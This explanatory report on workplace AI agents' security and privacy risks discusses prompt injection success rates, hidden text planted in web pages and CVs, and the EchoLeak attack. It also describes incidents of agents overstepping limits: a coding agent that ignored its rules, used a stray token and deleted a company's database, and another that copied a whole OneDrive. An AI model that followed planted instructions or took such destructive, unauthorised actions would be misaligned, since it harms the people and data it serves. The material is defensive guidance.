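|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% |

The last column is only a rough way to compare these figures with the competition's, because it assumes that the 15 attacks succeed or fail independently. They probably don't, since an agent that resists three attacks in a scenario is likely to resist the fourth. By this measure, attacks succeed about a third as often against the best models of late 2026 as they did against the best model in the competition.

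The two models at the bottom of the table are open-weight, which means their developers publish the files so anyone can run them. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that a company hosting such a model itself will want to know how the model behaves by default. The company would have to supply any further protection.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October 2026 results for GPT-6 Sol, which now has a successor. In tests, the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of attacks that came through outside content. It therefore failed against one direct attack in 10,000 and about one indirect attack in 35. An agent that reads CVs is exposed to the indirect kind. Anthropic, in its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, called that model its most robust so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection,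 which compares it only with Anthropic's own earlier models.

Anyone choosing a product from such figures should be careful, because the developers test different things. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared their 2026 safety documents. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with a benchmark from Gray Swan and the British institute, an automated attack tool, and its own test of 129 browser environments. OpenAI used an internal test of GPT-5.5's connections to outside services. A model's 97% score on one developer's test does not show how it would do on the other's.

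### How much planted text is out there

A success rate matters only if agents come across planted text. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched 1.2 billion public web pages from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many of the 27,860 matches came from tutorials and news articles that only discuss the technique, so two reviewers sorted the matches, some in groups and some one at a time. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

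Most of this text has no criminal purpose. Results from two other search services brought the collection to about 15,400 instances, some of which served more than one purpose. The largest group, nearly 8,900, was meant to make an AI system produce nonsense. Around 4,100 were instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 were meant to make automated visitors reveal that they were automated. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information.

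Job candidates and employers both use text aimed at AI systems. Khodayari and Acharya found 48 instances, on 23 sites, of text promoting a candidate to hiring software. They also found application forms with text meant to catch applicants who had let an AI agent fill in the form.

About 87% of the instances were invisible to a human visitor. Most sat in parts of a page that browsers never display, and others were hidden by using tiny letters, text that matched the background colour, or another element placed on top. About two thirds of the pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier already contained the text.

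One page in 124,000 is a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses new wordings and most other languages, and this one could not read text inside images. Common Crawl does not reach pages behind a login, and a site can show an AI agent something different from what it shows the archive. The figure is also from October 2025, and Khodayari and Acharya cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious instances in February 2026 than in November 2025.

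Common Crawl holds no email attachments, which is the larger gap for the coordinator. Applicants have an obvious reason to influence hiring software and most people who publish web pages don't, so planted text may well be more common in CVs than on the web. The 48 instances aimed at hiring software show that some applicants try it, but not what share.

The researchers also tested whether models follow the planted text they had found. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different instances, with each page in four formats, and read all 5,200 answers. Small models followed the text in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Models followed it in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they also received the page's code, which shows that somebody has hidden a passage. A tool that strips a CV down to plain text removes the same clues.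 The test covered only summaries, so it didn't measure how often planted text leads to harmful actions.

### No mistake by the user

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. According to Cross, attackers could use planted text to take data out of an organisation with no action by the user. In a 2025 paper, Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral called it the first real "zero-click" prompt injection against a language model product in use.

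A zero-click attack works without the victim opening an attachment, following a link or approving a request. An assistant that searches its user's messages and files to answer a question can bring a stranger's text into its context even if the user has never opened the message. Phishing training could not protect employees in this case, and only the company that ran the assistant could fix the flaw.

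Some of what staff know about phishing also applies to attacks on agents. Both attacks arrive through ordinary channels, from people who claim authority they don't have, and both take little effort to repeat. Dziemian and colleagues found that promises of reward and threats of punishment, which have long been used to manipulate people, were among the more successful ways of manipulating agents. Staff can question an agent's actions as they would a strange email. An agent screening CVs has no reason to write to an address outside the company that belongs to none of the candidates, and a coordinator who sees it try should stop the run and report it.

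But training staff does not change the model, which now does the reading. Differences among staff also protect a company. If a fraudulent email goes to 200 people, some will be suspicious, and one may report it in time to warn the rest. If all 200 use the same agent, the same model reads every copy, so text that works in one mailbox has a fair chance of working in the others.

The rule "do not open suspicious files" doesn't work here because all 34 applications come from strangers, so refusing unknown files would mean refusing to recruit. The file with the planted paragraph also doesn't have to look suspicious. It may come from a real person with a real work history who read somewhere that hidden text helps an application.

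It is safer to assume that anything from outside the company may contain instructions for the agent, whoever sent it. It therefore helps for the coordinator or an administrator to decide, before the run, what an agent reading such material will be able to do.

### What training and filters achieve

Developers harden a model by attacking it with automated tools and training it to resist the attacks that work. Training on more attacks does not always make the model more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment at the universities of Waterloo and Zhejiang and the Swedish institute KTH, in which researchers used two such tools on the same small model. One tool collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. After training, the researchers tried new attacks on 40 tasks where they knew the untrained model was weak.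 At worst, the attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 for the smaller one. The larger collection apparently consisted mostly of the same few methods in different words.

The test was small, with only forty tasks, but the larger collection also did worse in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. This is a reason to ask how many different kinds of attack there were when a vendor advertises thousands of test attacks.

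The same researchers built a training method that rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and teaches the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still got through on up to 10% of the weak tasks. The training did not make the agent overcautious, and one hardened model's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 62% to 65%.

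Other products use a filter, separate software that scans material for attacks before the model reads it. In the same tests, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the new training method did. But it discarded every document it flagged, along with the information the agent needed, and under one attack the agent using it finished only 16% of its users' tasks. In recruitment, a filter might discard an honest application for a security job because it describes work on prompt injection, and the coordinator might never know.

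David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can always word a request differently, and tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. A model may also point out planted text and still follow it, as happened in six of Khodayari and Acharya's runs.

The remaining risk depends on how many outside documents the agent reads, what share of them contain planted text, and how often that text works. A hypothetical company that receives 5,000 applications a year, one in 200 of them with planted text, faces 25 attempts a year. If 1% succeed, that is about one success every four years. The company knows how many applications it receives, but it has little evidence about how many contain planted text, and its only evidence about the success rate comes from tests that may not resemble its own use. An attacker who targets this company can also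 send many applications and improve the text each time, in which case these averages no longer apply.

David C's test is whether the company can tolerate the attacks that still succeed. If it can't, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job. The coordinator's company can probably tolerate interviewing an unqualified applicant, because someone will soon notice. It can't tolerate an email that sends 33 other people's applications to a stranger, and the hidden paragraph that causes the interview could also cause the email if the agent is able to send it.

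## What data can leave the organisation when staff use an agent?

Data leaves the company even when the agent does exactly what the coordinator asked and no CV contains a hidden paragraph meant to influence the agent. In most office products the model runs on the provider's servers, so whatever enters the agent's context goes there too. By the end of the run, the provider has received the text of 34 applications, including home addresses, phone numbers and perhaps the illness behind a gap in someone's work history.

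Employers commonly tell staff never to paste confidential data into an AI tool. That rule suits a chatbot, which receives little beyond what someone types or uploads. An agent can fetch data itself, so the applications would still reach the provider even if the coordinator followed the rule.

### Seven routes out of one task

In the recruitment example, data can move by seven routes. The rule about pasting covers only the text and files that the coordinator supplies.

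| Route | Who chose to share the data | Who can see it | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and files the user supplies | The coordinator | The AI provider, and the employer's administrators on a business account | The user or employer can delete it, with exceptions |
| Data fetched from connected accounts | The model, within access the coordinator granted | The same | The same |
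| Search queries and web addresses | The model | The search company and the owners of the sites visited | Rarely |
| Calls to outside tools | The model, after someone connected the tool | The tool's operator | Only on the operator's terms |
| Saved memory | The coordinator or the product's settings | The provider, and the agent in later runs | The coordinator can delete it, but not what later runs did with it |
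| Provider logs | The provider, under its terms | Authorised staff and contractors | Not before the provider's own deadline |
| Shared links | Whoever creates the link | Anyone the link admits | The link can be switched off, but copies remain |

People may share more than they intend even by the route they know best. The coordinator might attach last year's spreadsheet to show the agent the layout, forgetting that a second tab lists what each new employee was paid. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) found that uploaded files made up 13.9% of the exposures it recorded but 68.8% of those involving employees' personal information. Harmonic sells software for monitoring how staff use AI.

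The coordinator grants access to a connected mailbox once, and the model then chooses which messages to open. A search for "application" may return a colleague's application for parental leave. If the agent opens it, the text goes to the provider even if the model doesn't use it.

An agent can also copy data in bulk. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* reports a story from Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast about an employee who gave an agent their login details so it could gather research data. The agent copied the organisation's entire OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, to an outside storage account. The login stayed active after the employee left, and the agent kept running until security tools detected the unusual activity. The story comes from a vendor and doesn't name the organisation.

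Search queries are easier to overlook because people don't think of them as sending a document. To check a work history, the agent might search the web for a candidate's name together with a former employer and the words "unfair dismissal". The search company then holds a sensitive guess about a named person. Web addresses can also carry data, since many sites put search words into the address, and the site's owner receives the whole address. TechRadar's *The biggest AI security risk is doing nothing* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology company's co-founder, warns that an agent can put company data into a search query or web address without anyone noticing. An attacker who has planted text for the agent to read can also get data out this way.

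When an agent calls an outside tool, the model decides what to send by reading the tool's description. If a scheduling tool's description lists "relevant candidate details" as an input, the model may send the whole CV when a name and email address would be enough. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a travel booking tool and cites earlier research showing that outside tools often collect more data than they need. The employer's agreement with the AI provider may not cover what the tool's operator does with the CV.

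Saved memory carries data from one task to another. A note about one candidate's health could turn up months later while the agent drafts something for another department. Settings that sound private may only partly prevent this. OpenAI says its temporary chats don't create or update memories, but they can still use saved ones if the user keeps personalisation on.

A shared link to a conversation with an agent can expose the work behind a result. The coordinator might send the hiring manager a link to the whole conversation instead of the finished spreadsheet, and the conversation may quote CVs at length. Who can open the link depends on the product and its settings.

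### Files nobody meant the coordinator to see

Data can also reach the wrong person without leaving the company. Suppose that three years ago someone in finance shared a folder of salary reviews with all staff, as a quick way to get it to two managers. The coordinator can open that folder but doesn't know it exists. When the coordinator asks the agent to suggest a salary for the interview invitations, the agent searches everything the coordinator's account can open and finds the reviews.

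Security specialists call this oversharing. The agent used a permission the coordinator had, so no software failed. Before agents, the folder was protected mainly because it was hard to find. If the agent then bases its offer on a named colleague's pay and puts the comparison in the invitation, a candidate learns that colleague's pay too. The coordinator may approve the email without knowing where the figure came from.

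Some evidence suggests that such cases are becoming more common. Netskope, a security company that inspects its customers' network traffic, counts what it calls downstream violations, in which an AI service returns data that company policy bars the user or agent from having. It reported that in the year to July 2026 these rose from 12 to 31 a week in the average organisation, and from 72 to 206 in the quarter of organisations with the most. Netskope attributes the rise to the growing number of connections between AI systems and company data. Its count includes unrelated cases, such as a chatbot writing code where the company forbids it. The count probably misses many real cases, since a file nobody marked as sensitive is unlikely to trigger a rule.

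Giving the agent an account with narrower access would help. So would finding and restricting folders that are open too widely, since they expose the same data to any employee who looks.

### Can people judge which data an agent needs?

One way to address all these routes is to ask the user before the agent shares each item. Wu and colleagues tested how well people make that decision, using responses from 203 people in the United States after excluding two for invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant. Each saw 20 requests for data, in situations such as booking travel or managing money, and chose to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. Five of the requests included data that the task did not need. Every request carried a warning that the agent or its tools might ask for too much.

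No participant made the right choice for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. Participants shared too much far more often than too little. They shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was needed, and they still shared more than a third of the data they recognised as unnecessary.

People were more careful with data that sounded sensitive. They withheld social security numbers 46.3% of the time, even though the task required them, but overshared the name of an office chat workspace in 88.9% of cases. A recruitment coordinator would probably protect applicants' bank details but approve sharing a job title or an interview time, even though either could reveal to an applicant's current employer that the applicant is looking for work.

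The participants were deciding about imaginary tasks and, in effect, their own data, whereas the coordinator handles other people's data during a working day, with 34 applications to get through. Concern for applicants might make someone stricter and a heavy workload might make them less strict, but the study can't show which effect is larger.

The researchers also built a model to predict each person's choices so that software could ask them less often. It agreed with the person 85.1% of the time, but it would have shared about 15% of the data that people had refused to share. When the model made only its most confident predictions, agreement rose to 94.4%, but people had to decide the other 74% of requests themselves. Because these figures measure agreement with the user, a model that perfectly copied someone who overshares would overshare too.

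### What changes with the account

The provider receives the context whichever account the coordinator uses, but the account determines what the provider may do with it and what the employer can control. OpenAI's help pages for individuals and *Enterprise privacy at OpenAI*, its statement of commitments to business customers, show the difference.

| | Personal ChatGPT account | Business ChatGPT account |
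|---|---|---|
| Use for training | Allowed unless the user opts out | Off unless the organisation opts in |
| Control of retention | The user, by deleting chats | Administrators, in some versions |
| Deleted chats | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Administrator access | None for the employer | Administrators can view, export and delete staff chats |

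According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out of training applies to new conversations, so an employee who opts out late does not cover earlier ones. Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may also read personal chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the company's models.

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI usually erases it within a month, but there are exceptions for both personal and business accounts. OpenAI can keep personal chats longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated them from the user's account. For business customers, it has widened its exception from legal requirements to include preventing harm to its services or to other people, according to The Ledger, a newsletter that compared the old and new terms. Courts can also interfere with deletion,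 and OpenAI published an explanation for customers after a court order connected with The New York Times' demands for data.

Anthropic says it keeps chats from personal accounts for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. It also keeps feedback for five years, so a coordinator who gives a poor CV summary a thumbs-down on a personal account may cause the whole conversation to be kept that long. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but not text copied into the conversation. For companies that build on its models directly, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days, with exceptions for the law, misuse and separate agreements.

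A business account doesn't always delete data sooner than a personal one. Slack's listing for OpenAI's agents gives 90 days as the shortest retention period an administrator can set, although deleted conversations are removed within 30 days. The main advantage for the employer is control, because an administrator can still find out which applications went where if the coordinator leaves. Staff may see that control as a reason to use a personal account. Neither kind of account changes what the agent types into a search engine or sends to a third-party tool.

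### How many people use unapproved tools?

Articles about unapproved AI use, or shadow AI, often quote the same four measurements, which come from Gartner (2026), an earlier report by Netskope, Harmonic Security, and Ivanti's *Reshaping Flexible Work* (2025). Gartner sells research and advice, and the other three companies sell software that they present as part of the remedy.

| Who measured | How | Result |
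|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Survey of 175 employees, May to November 2025 | Over 57% use personal AI accounts for work; 33% admit entering sensitive information into unapproved tools |
| Netskope | Customers' network traffic, October 2024 to October 2025 | 47% of AI users use personal AI apps, down from 78% |
| Harmonic Security | 1 million prompts and 20,000 files, recorded by a browser extension, April to June 2025 | 4.37% of prompts and 22% of files contained sensitive content |
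| Ivanti | Survey of over 6,000 office workers, February 2025 | 46% say their employer did not provide some or all of the AI tools they use |

These figures don't measure the same thing. Even if Gartner's sample were random, it is small enough that chance alone could move either percentage by about seven points. Ivanti's 46% is described as a share of office workers, but only 42% of them said they used generative AI at work, so the 46% probably refers to people who use AI tools of some kind. Employers may also allow tools they didn't provide.

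Netskope's 47% is a share of AI users, although TechTarget repeats it as a share of employees. Netskope's report puts monthly AI users at 15% of people in the average organisation, so personal AI users would be about 7% of everyone there. Its later report finds that 30% of AI users have only personal apps and 14% use both personal and employer-supplied ones, for a total of 44%. It also finds that the decline stopped around March 2026 and has slightly reversed. The later report counts far more people as AI users, so the two may not be strictly comparable, but both suggest that personal use persists after employers supply an alternative.

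Harmonic Security reports that 47.8% of sensitive prompts and files went through ChatGPT Enterprise, which employers buy, so its figures include data sent to approved services. Its sample covers only browser activity by customers who had installed its software. Those customers may be more careful than most, and the company used its own software to classify content as sensitive. Harmonic Security's *GenAI in the Enterprise* found that the share of files with sensitive content rose to 26.38% in the following quarter.

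The percentage of files that are sensitive is easy to misuse. Juncker told a conference audience that 100 people sending 20 prompts a day would send out 80 sensitive prompts and about 400 sensitive files. The file estimate assumes that every prompt includes a file. Harmonic Security's sample had one file for every 50 prompts, and at that rate the same 100 people would send about nine sensitive files a day.

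Other widely quoted figures are shares of conversations or of companies. Writing for Akamai, another security vendor, Gomez (2026) says in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts. Fortune (2025) reports an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought an official subscription, while employees at over 90% of companies used personal tools. A company of 5,000 people could be included in that 90% even if only a few of them used personal tools.

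### Would a ban help?

Netskope argues for blocking unwanted services. Nine in ten of the organisations it studied block at least some AI apps, and it says these policies "have generally been very effective". Over a year, the number of AI apps it tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600, while the average number in use at an organisation rose only from six to eight. Blocking can be sensible where a service can't work without sensitive text. For example, the most frequently blocked app was ZeroGPT, which estimates whether AI wrote a piece of text, and a coordinator who suspected that AI wrote a covering letter might paste the whole letter into it.

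But the average might have stayed near eight without any blocking, since few people would want to use 1,600 apps. Network records also can't show whether someone blocked at the office finished the job on a phone, so Netskope couldn't easily tell whether a ban had ended personal use or just moved it elsewhere.

Opponents of bans rely on that second possibility. Shepherd, an executive at Ivanti, argues that blanket bans drive unapproved use "further underground", and Harmonic Security's *How Many AI Tools Are Employees Using?* says that blocking doesn't work because employees find a way round it. Neither gives data on how staff behaved after a ban, and both companies sell alternatives to one.

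Ivanti's surveys suggest that bans are not the main reason staff hide their AI use. Ivanti's *Tech Disruptions Cost Companies Millions of Dollars in Lost Productivity Annually* reports that 93% of companies have not banned AI, but 32% of the AI users in its survey of office workers hid their use. The reasons they gave included keeping a secret advantage (36%), fear of losing their job (30%) and not wanting people to question their ability (27%). Bans could still make the secrecy worse, because an employee who has broken one has another reason not to report sending an applicant's medical details to the wrong service.

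Giving staff a good AI tool reduces their need for personal ones but doesn't remove it. Dynamic Business quotes a Gartner analyst saying that 88% of employees with access to an employer's AI tool also use personal ones for work. In Netskope's later traffic data, only about one in five people on a managed app also used a personal one. The gap may be partly because Netskope can't see use on phones and home computers, and partly because a survey counts people who use personal tools only occasionally.

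The evidence supports banning particular services and offering an approved alternative better than it supports banning AI as a whole. Employers also have a way to enforce a ban on an agent that they don't have with a chatbot. An employee can retype a paragraph into a chatbot on their phone whatever the policy says, but an outside agent can connect to the company mailbox only if the company's systems accept the connection, and an administrator can usually refuse it. This control fails if the employee gives the agent their password, as the employee in Juncker's story did.

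## How much access should an agent be given?

An administrator who lets an agent connect to the company mailbox still has to decide what it can do there. Restricting its access limits the damage a bad choice can do, though it doesn't improve the model's choices.

### Whose access does the agent use?

An agent can use the account of the person using it, receive limited access from that person, or have its own account.

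Inherited access takes the least setting up, because the agent works as the coordinator and can open, change or send whatever the coordinator can. Coding agents usually work this way, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes how they gain the user's files, saved credentials and network connection on installation. A recruitment agent with inherited access could read the applications, but also the coordinator's messages about a colleague's grievance. The company's records might also attribute everything the agent did to the coordinator.

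Users usually grant limited access by connecting an app and approving its request, for example to read their email. Most of these requests use OAuth, a standard that lets someone give one program access to their account in another without handing over the password. The grant consists of named scopes, each covering a set of actions. One scope might allow reading mail, and another reading, sending and deleting it.

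The coordinator accepts or refuses the scopes, but the app's developer chose which ones to request. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studied the scopes for 517 of Google's programming interfaces. Where several scopes would permit the same action, Google leaves the choice to the developer. Many apps could work with less access than they get. *OAuthHub* (2026) judged that its method of narrowing access could work for all but six of the 218 connected apps it examined.

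Even the narrowest access an agent can be given may be too broad. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, give the example of someone who wants an agent to create one calendar event but must give it access to the whole calendar, including the power to change existing events. However, access normally can't let the agent do more than the user already could. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* notes that connecting an app to ChatGPT does not override permissions in the source system.

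The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own identity, with its own keys. An administrator could give the recruitment agent an account that can open only the applications mailbox and the candidate spreadsheet. The agent can't open the salary folder as long as the administrator keeps its account out of the "all staff" group. The records also show which actions were the agent's and which were the coordinator's, and the administrator can switch the agent off without locking the coordinator out.

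However, an agent with its own account can have more power than the person instructing it. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and has write access across the file system. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes security records that this person could not have deleted alone. A valid key shows only which agent is making a request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that software should therefore check each action against what the person behind it delegated.

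### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account.

The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It needed a token to do this, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live data and the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

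The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

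IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes the agent as having blanket permission to run deletion commands. Nobody at PocketOS had meant to grant that permission. The agent could read files on a developer's computer, and one of those files held a key to everything in the Railway account. A review of the agent's own settings would probably have missed this access.

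The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it ran one anyway. When Crane asked why, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The model generated that explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. There is much stronger evidence that the rules failed to prevent it.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Those tokens limit where a program can act, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do, so that a token for changing domains couldn't delete data anywhere.

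Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their data, already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same undo period for both. Other companies may also have safeguards on the screens their staff use but not on the connection an agent uses.

### What to grant

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. The principle dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder argued in a paper for starting with no access. Organisations rarely achieve least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing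 site GitHub.

The coordinator may not find every narrow option in a given product, but these are the ones to look for.

| Choice | Narrower grant | What the coordinator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write | Read applications and add spreadsheet rows | The agent can't correct existing rows |
| One folder or the whole drive | The folder for this vacancy | The agent can't find an old job description by itself |
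| Draft or send | Leave invitations as drafts | Someone has to send 11 emails |
| Expiry date | Access ends when the vacancy closes | Someone has to renew it for the next one |
| Reversible or irreversible | Archive messages but not delete them | Someone has to clear out old messages |

Write access often combines permissions that are worth granting separately. Sharma and Grossman point out that an agent asked to find room in a calendar might delete existing events to make space. Their experimental system, AC4A, pairs each action with the data it applies to, so an administrator could let an agent create events next Tuesday and Wednesday without letting it change or delete any. Software checks every call against those permissions. Ordinary calendar products may offer only "view" and "edit" permissions.

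Reversibility is a good guide to which permissions to narrow when there isn't time to narrow them all. An extra spreadsheet row takes a minute to remove, so broad permission to add rows does little harm. Permission to email candidates needs tighter limits because nobody can unsend an email. Permission to read sensitive files deserves as much care as permission to delete them, because nobody can take back data that has reached the wrong person.

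An expiry date matters because people forget what they have granted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that coding agents get a short-lived credential from a separate service for each operation and keep no lasting ones. An expired token would have been useless to the agent at PocketOS. But frequent expiry interrupts repeated work. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of agents that update a calendar every day and would need fresh permission each time.

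A hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows what can happen without that review. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. For convenience, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, because the records show a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

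A separate permission for approving payments would have limited the loss, and a regular review might have removed access the agent no longer needed. The agencies advise starting with little access and widening it in stages. The coordinator faces a less dramatic risk. Mailbox access granted for a warehouse vacancy in March may still be open in October, when the mailbox contains complaints from rejected candidates.

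### Can the agent choose the weakest tool itself?

Giving an agent every tool and relying on it to use the least powerful one that does the job would save work. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of their 544 scenarios had a task and six simulated tools that could all complete it, three of which had more power than the task needed. The researchers also made the weaker tools fail temporarily, with faults such as connection errors, and observed the agents for up to five turns.

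Six of the 11 models used a tool more powerful than the task needed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but tool failures affected even the better models. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped only a little once tools began to fail.

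The simulation used deliberately unreliable tools, so it probably overstates how often this happens in an office, and newer models may do better. It still suggests that an agent is most likely to use a more powerful tool than it needs when something has gone wrong, as at PocketOS. If the coordinator's agent has no powerful tool, a failed connection can't lead it to use one. People also need help deciding how much access to give, since nearly all the participants in the study by Wu and colleagues shared some data the task didn't need.

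### Abilities that are dangerous together

Least privilege is applied to one permission at a time, but some permissions are much riskier in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Since nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions, Willison advises users to avoid combining all three.

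An email tool can supply all three by itself, because it holds private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and sends mail. Removing the power to send mail may not be enough. Willison says data can also leave through any web request, including one that loads an image, and even through a link that the user clicks. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can't do that for someone who connects tools from several suppliers.

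Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta's rule is broader because it covers changes as well as communication. Suppose the recruitment agent reads CVs, sees other candidates' details and edits the spreadsheet, but has no connection to the outside. It avoids Willison's combination because it can't send anything out. It still breaks Meta's rule, and for good reason, because a hidden paragraph in a CV could make it alter a rival candidate's row. Meta adds that the rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or replace least privilege.

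### Which ability can the recruitment task do without?

The recruitment agent as first described has all three. Strangers write the CVs, the mailbox holds other people's data, and the agent sends invitations.

Untrusted content is the hardest to remove. Meta suggests that an email assistant might read messages only from trusted senders, but a recruiter needs to hear from strangers. Applicants couldn't hide instructions in a form that only had menus for years of experience and available days. But there would be little need for an agent, because an ordinary workflow could sort the answers, and the recruiter would miss details the menus don't cover, such as an applicant's experience leading volunteers.

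The coordinator can't remove private data either, since the applications themselves are private, but can reduce how much the agent sees at once. If the agent handles each application in a separate run, with access to that file alone, a paragraph planted in one application can expose little beyond that applicant's own details. The agent would need to add a row to the spreadsheet without reading the other rows. It could no longer compare candidates or notice that somebody had applied twice, and software would have to start 34 runs.

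Taking away the agent's ability to send email interferes least with the work. The agent drafts the invitations, and the coordinator sends the 11 emails after checking that each contains only what that candidate should see. The administrator also has to block the other ways the agent could send information out, including web browsing and calendar invitations.

Meta also suggests allowing email only to trusted recipients. That works poorly here because whoever planted the text is a candidate, and therefore a legitimate recipient. A list of approved addresses would let the agent send that person 33 other people's details. A fixed template is safer. The agent chooses who gets an invitation, and ordinary software fills in the name and time. However, no candidate gets a personal answer to a question.

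Some products have a setting that restricts the ways data can leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional mode that limits or turns off live web access, images in responses, file downloads, live connections to other services and ChatGPT's agent mode. A coordinator who turned it on in a personal account would be left with something close to a chatbot. In managed business accounts, administrators can decide which apps and which actions within them remain available, so they could allow reading the mailbox but block sending.

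The order of work can also help. Meta allows an agent to start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens anything private. The recruitment agent could look up typical pay for warehouse supervisors, go offline and then read the applications, but it couldn't go back online to check a candidate's former employer.

### Sandboxes, allow lists and separate agents

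A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent's programs can use only the files and network connections that someone has allowed. It is most useful for an agent that works with files or runs programs on someone's computer. A sandbox would have helped PocketOS if the file with the token had been outside it. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, leaves its sandbox off unless the user turns it on, and quotes its documentation, which describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox would do little for a coordinator worried about email, since the agent's ability to send it comes from the connected account.

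An allow list suits a task that needs only a few known sites. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can list the web domains it may visit and the kinds of request it may make. A recruitment agent might need only the company's careers site. Another useful restriction, from Meta's example of a travel assistant, is to let the agent visit only addresses supplied by trusted sources and none that it has composed, because a composed address can carry data. A permitted site may still accept posts or uploads, so the list should include only sites the company would trust with the data. For research that needs many sites, some agents have a "logged out" mode, in which they work without the user's credentials, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

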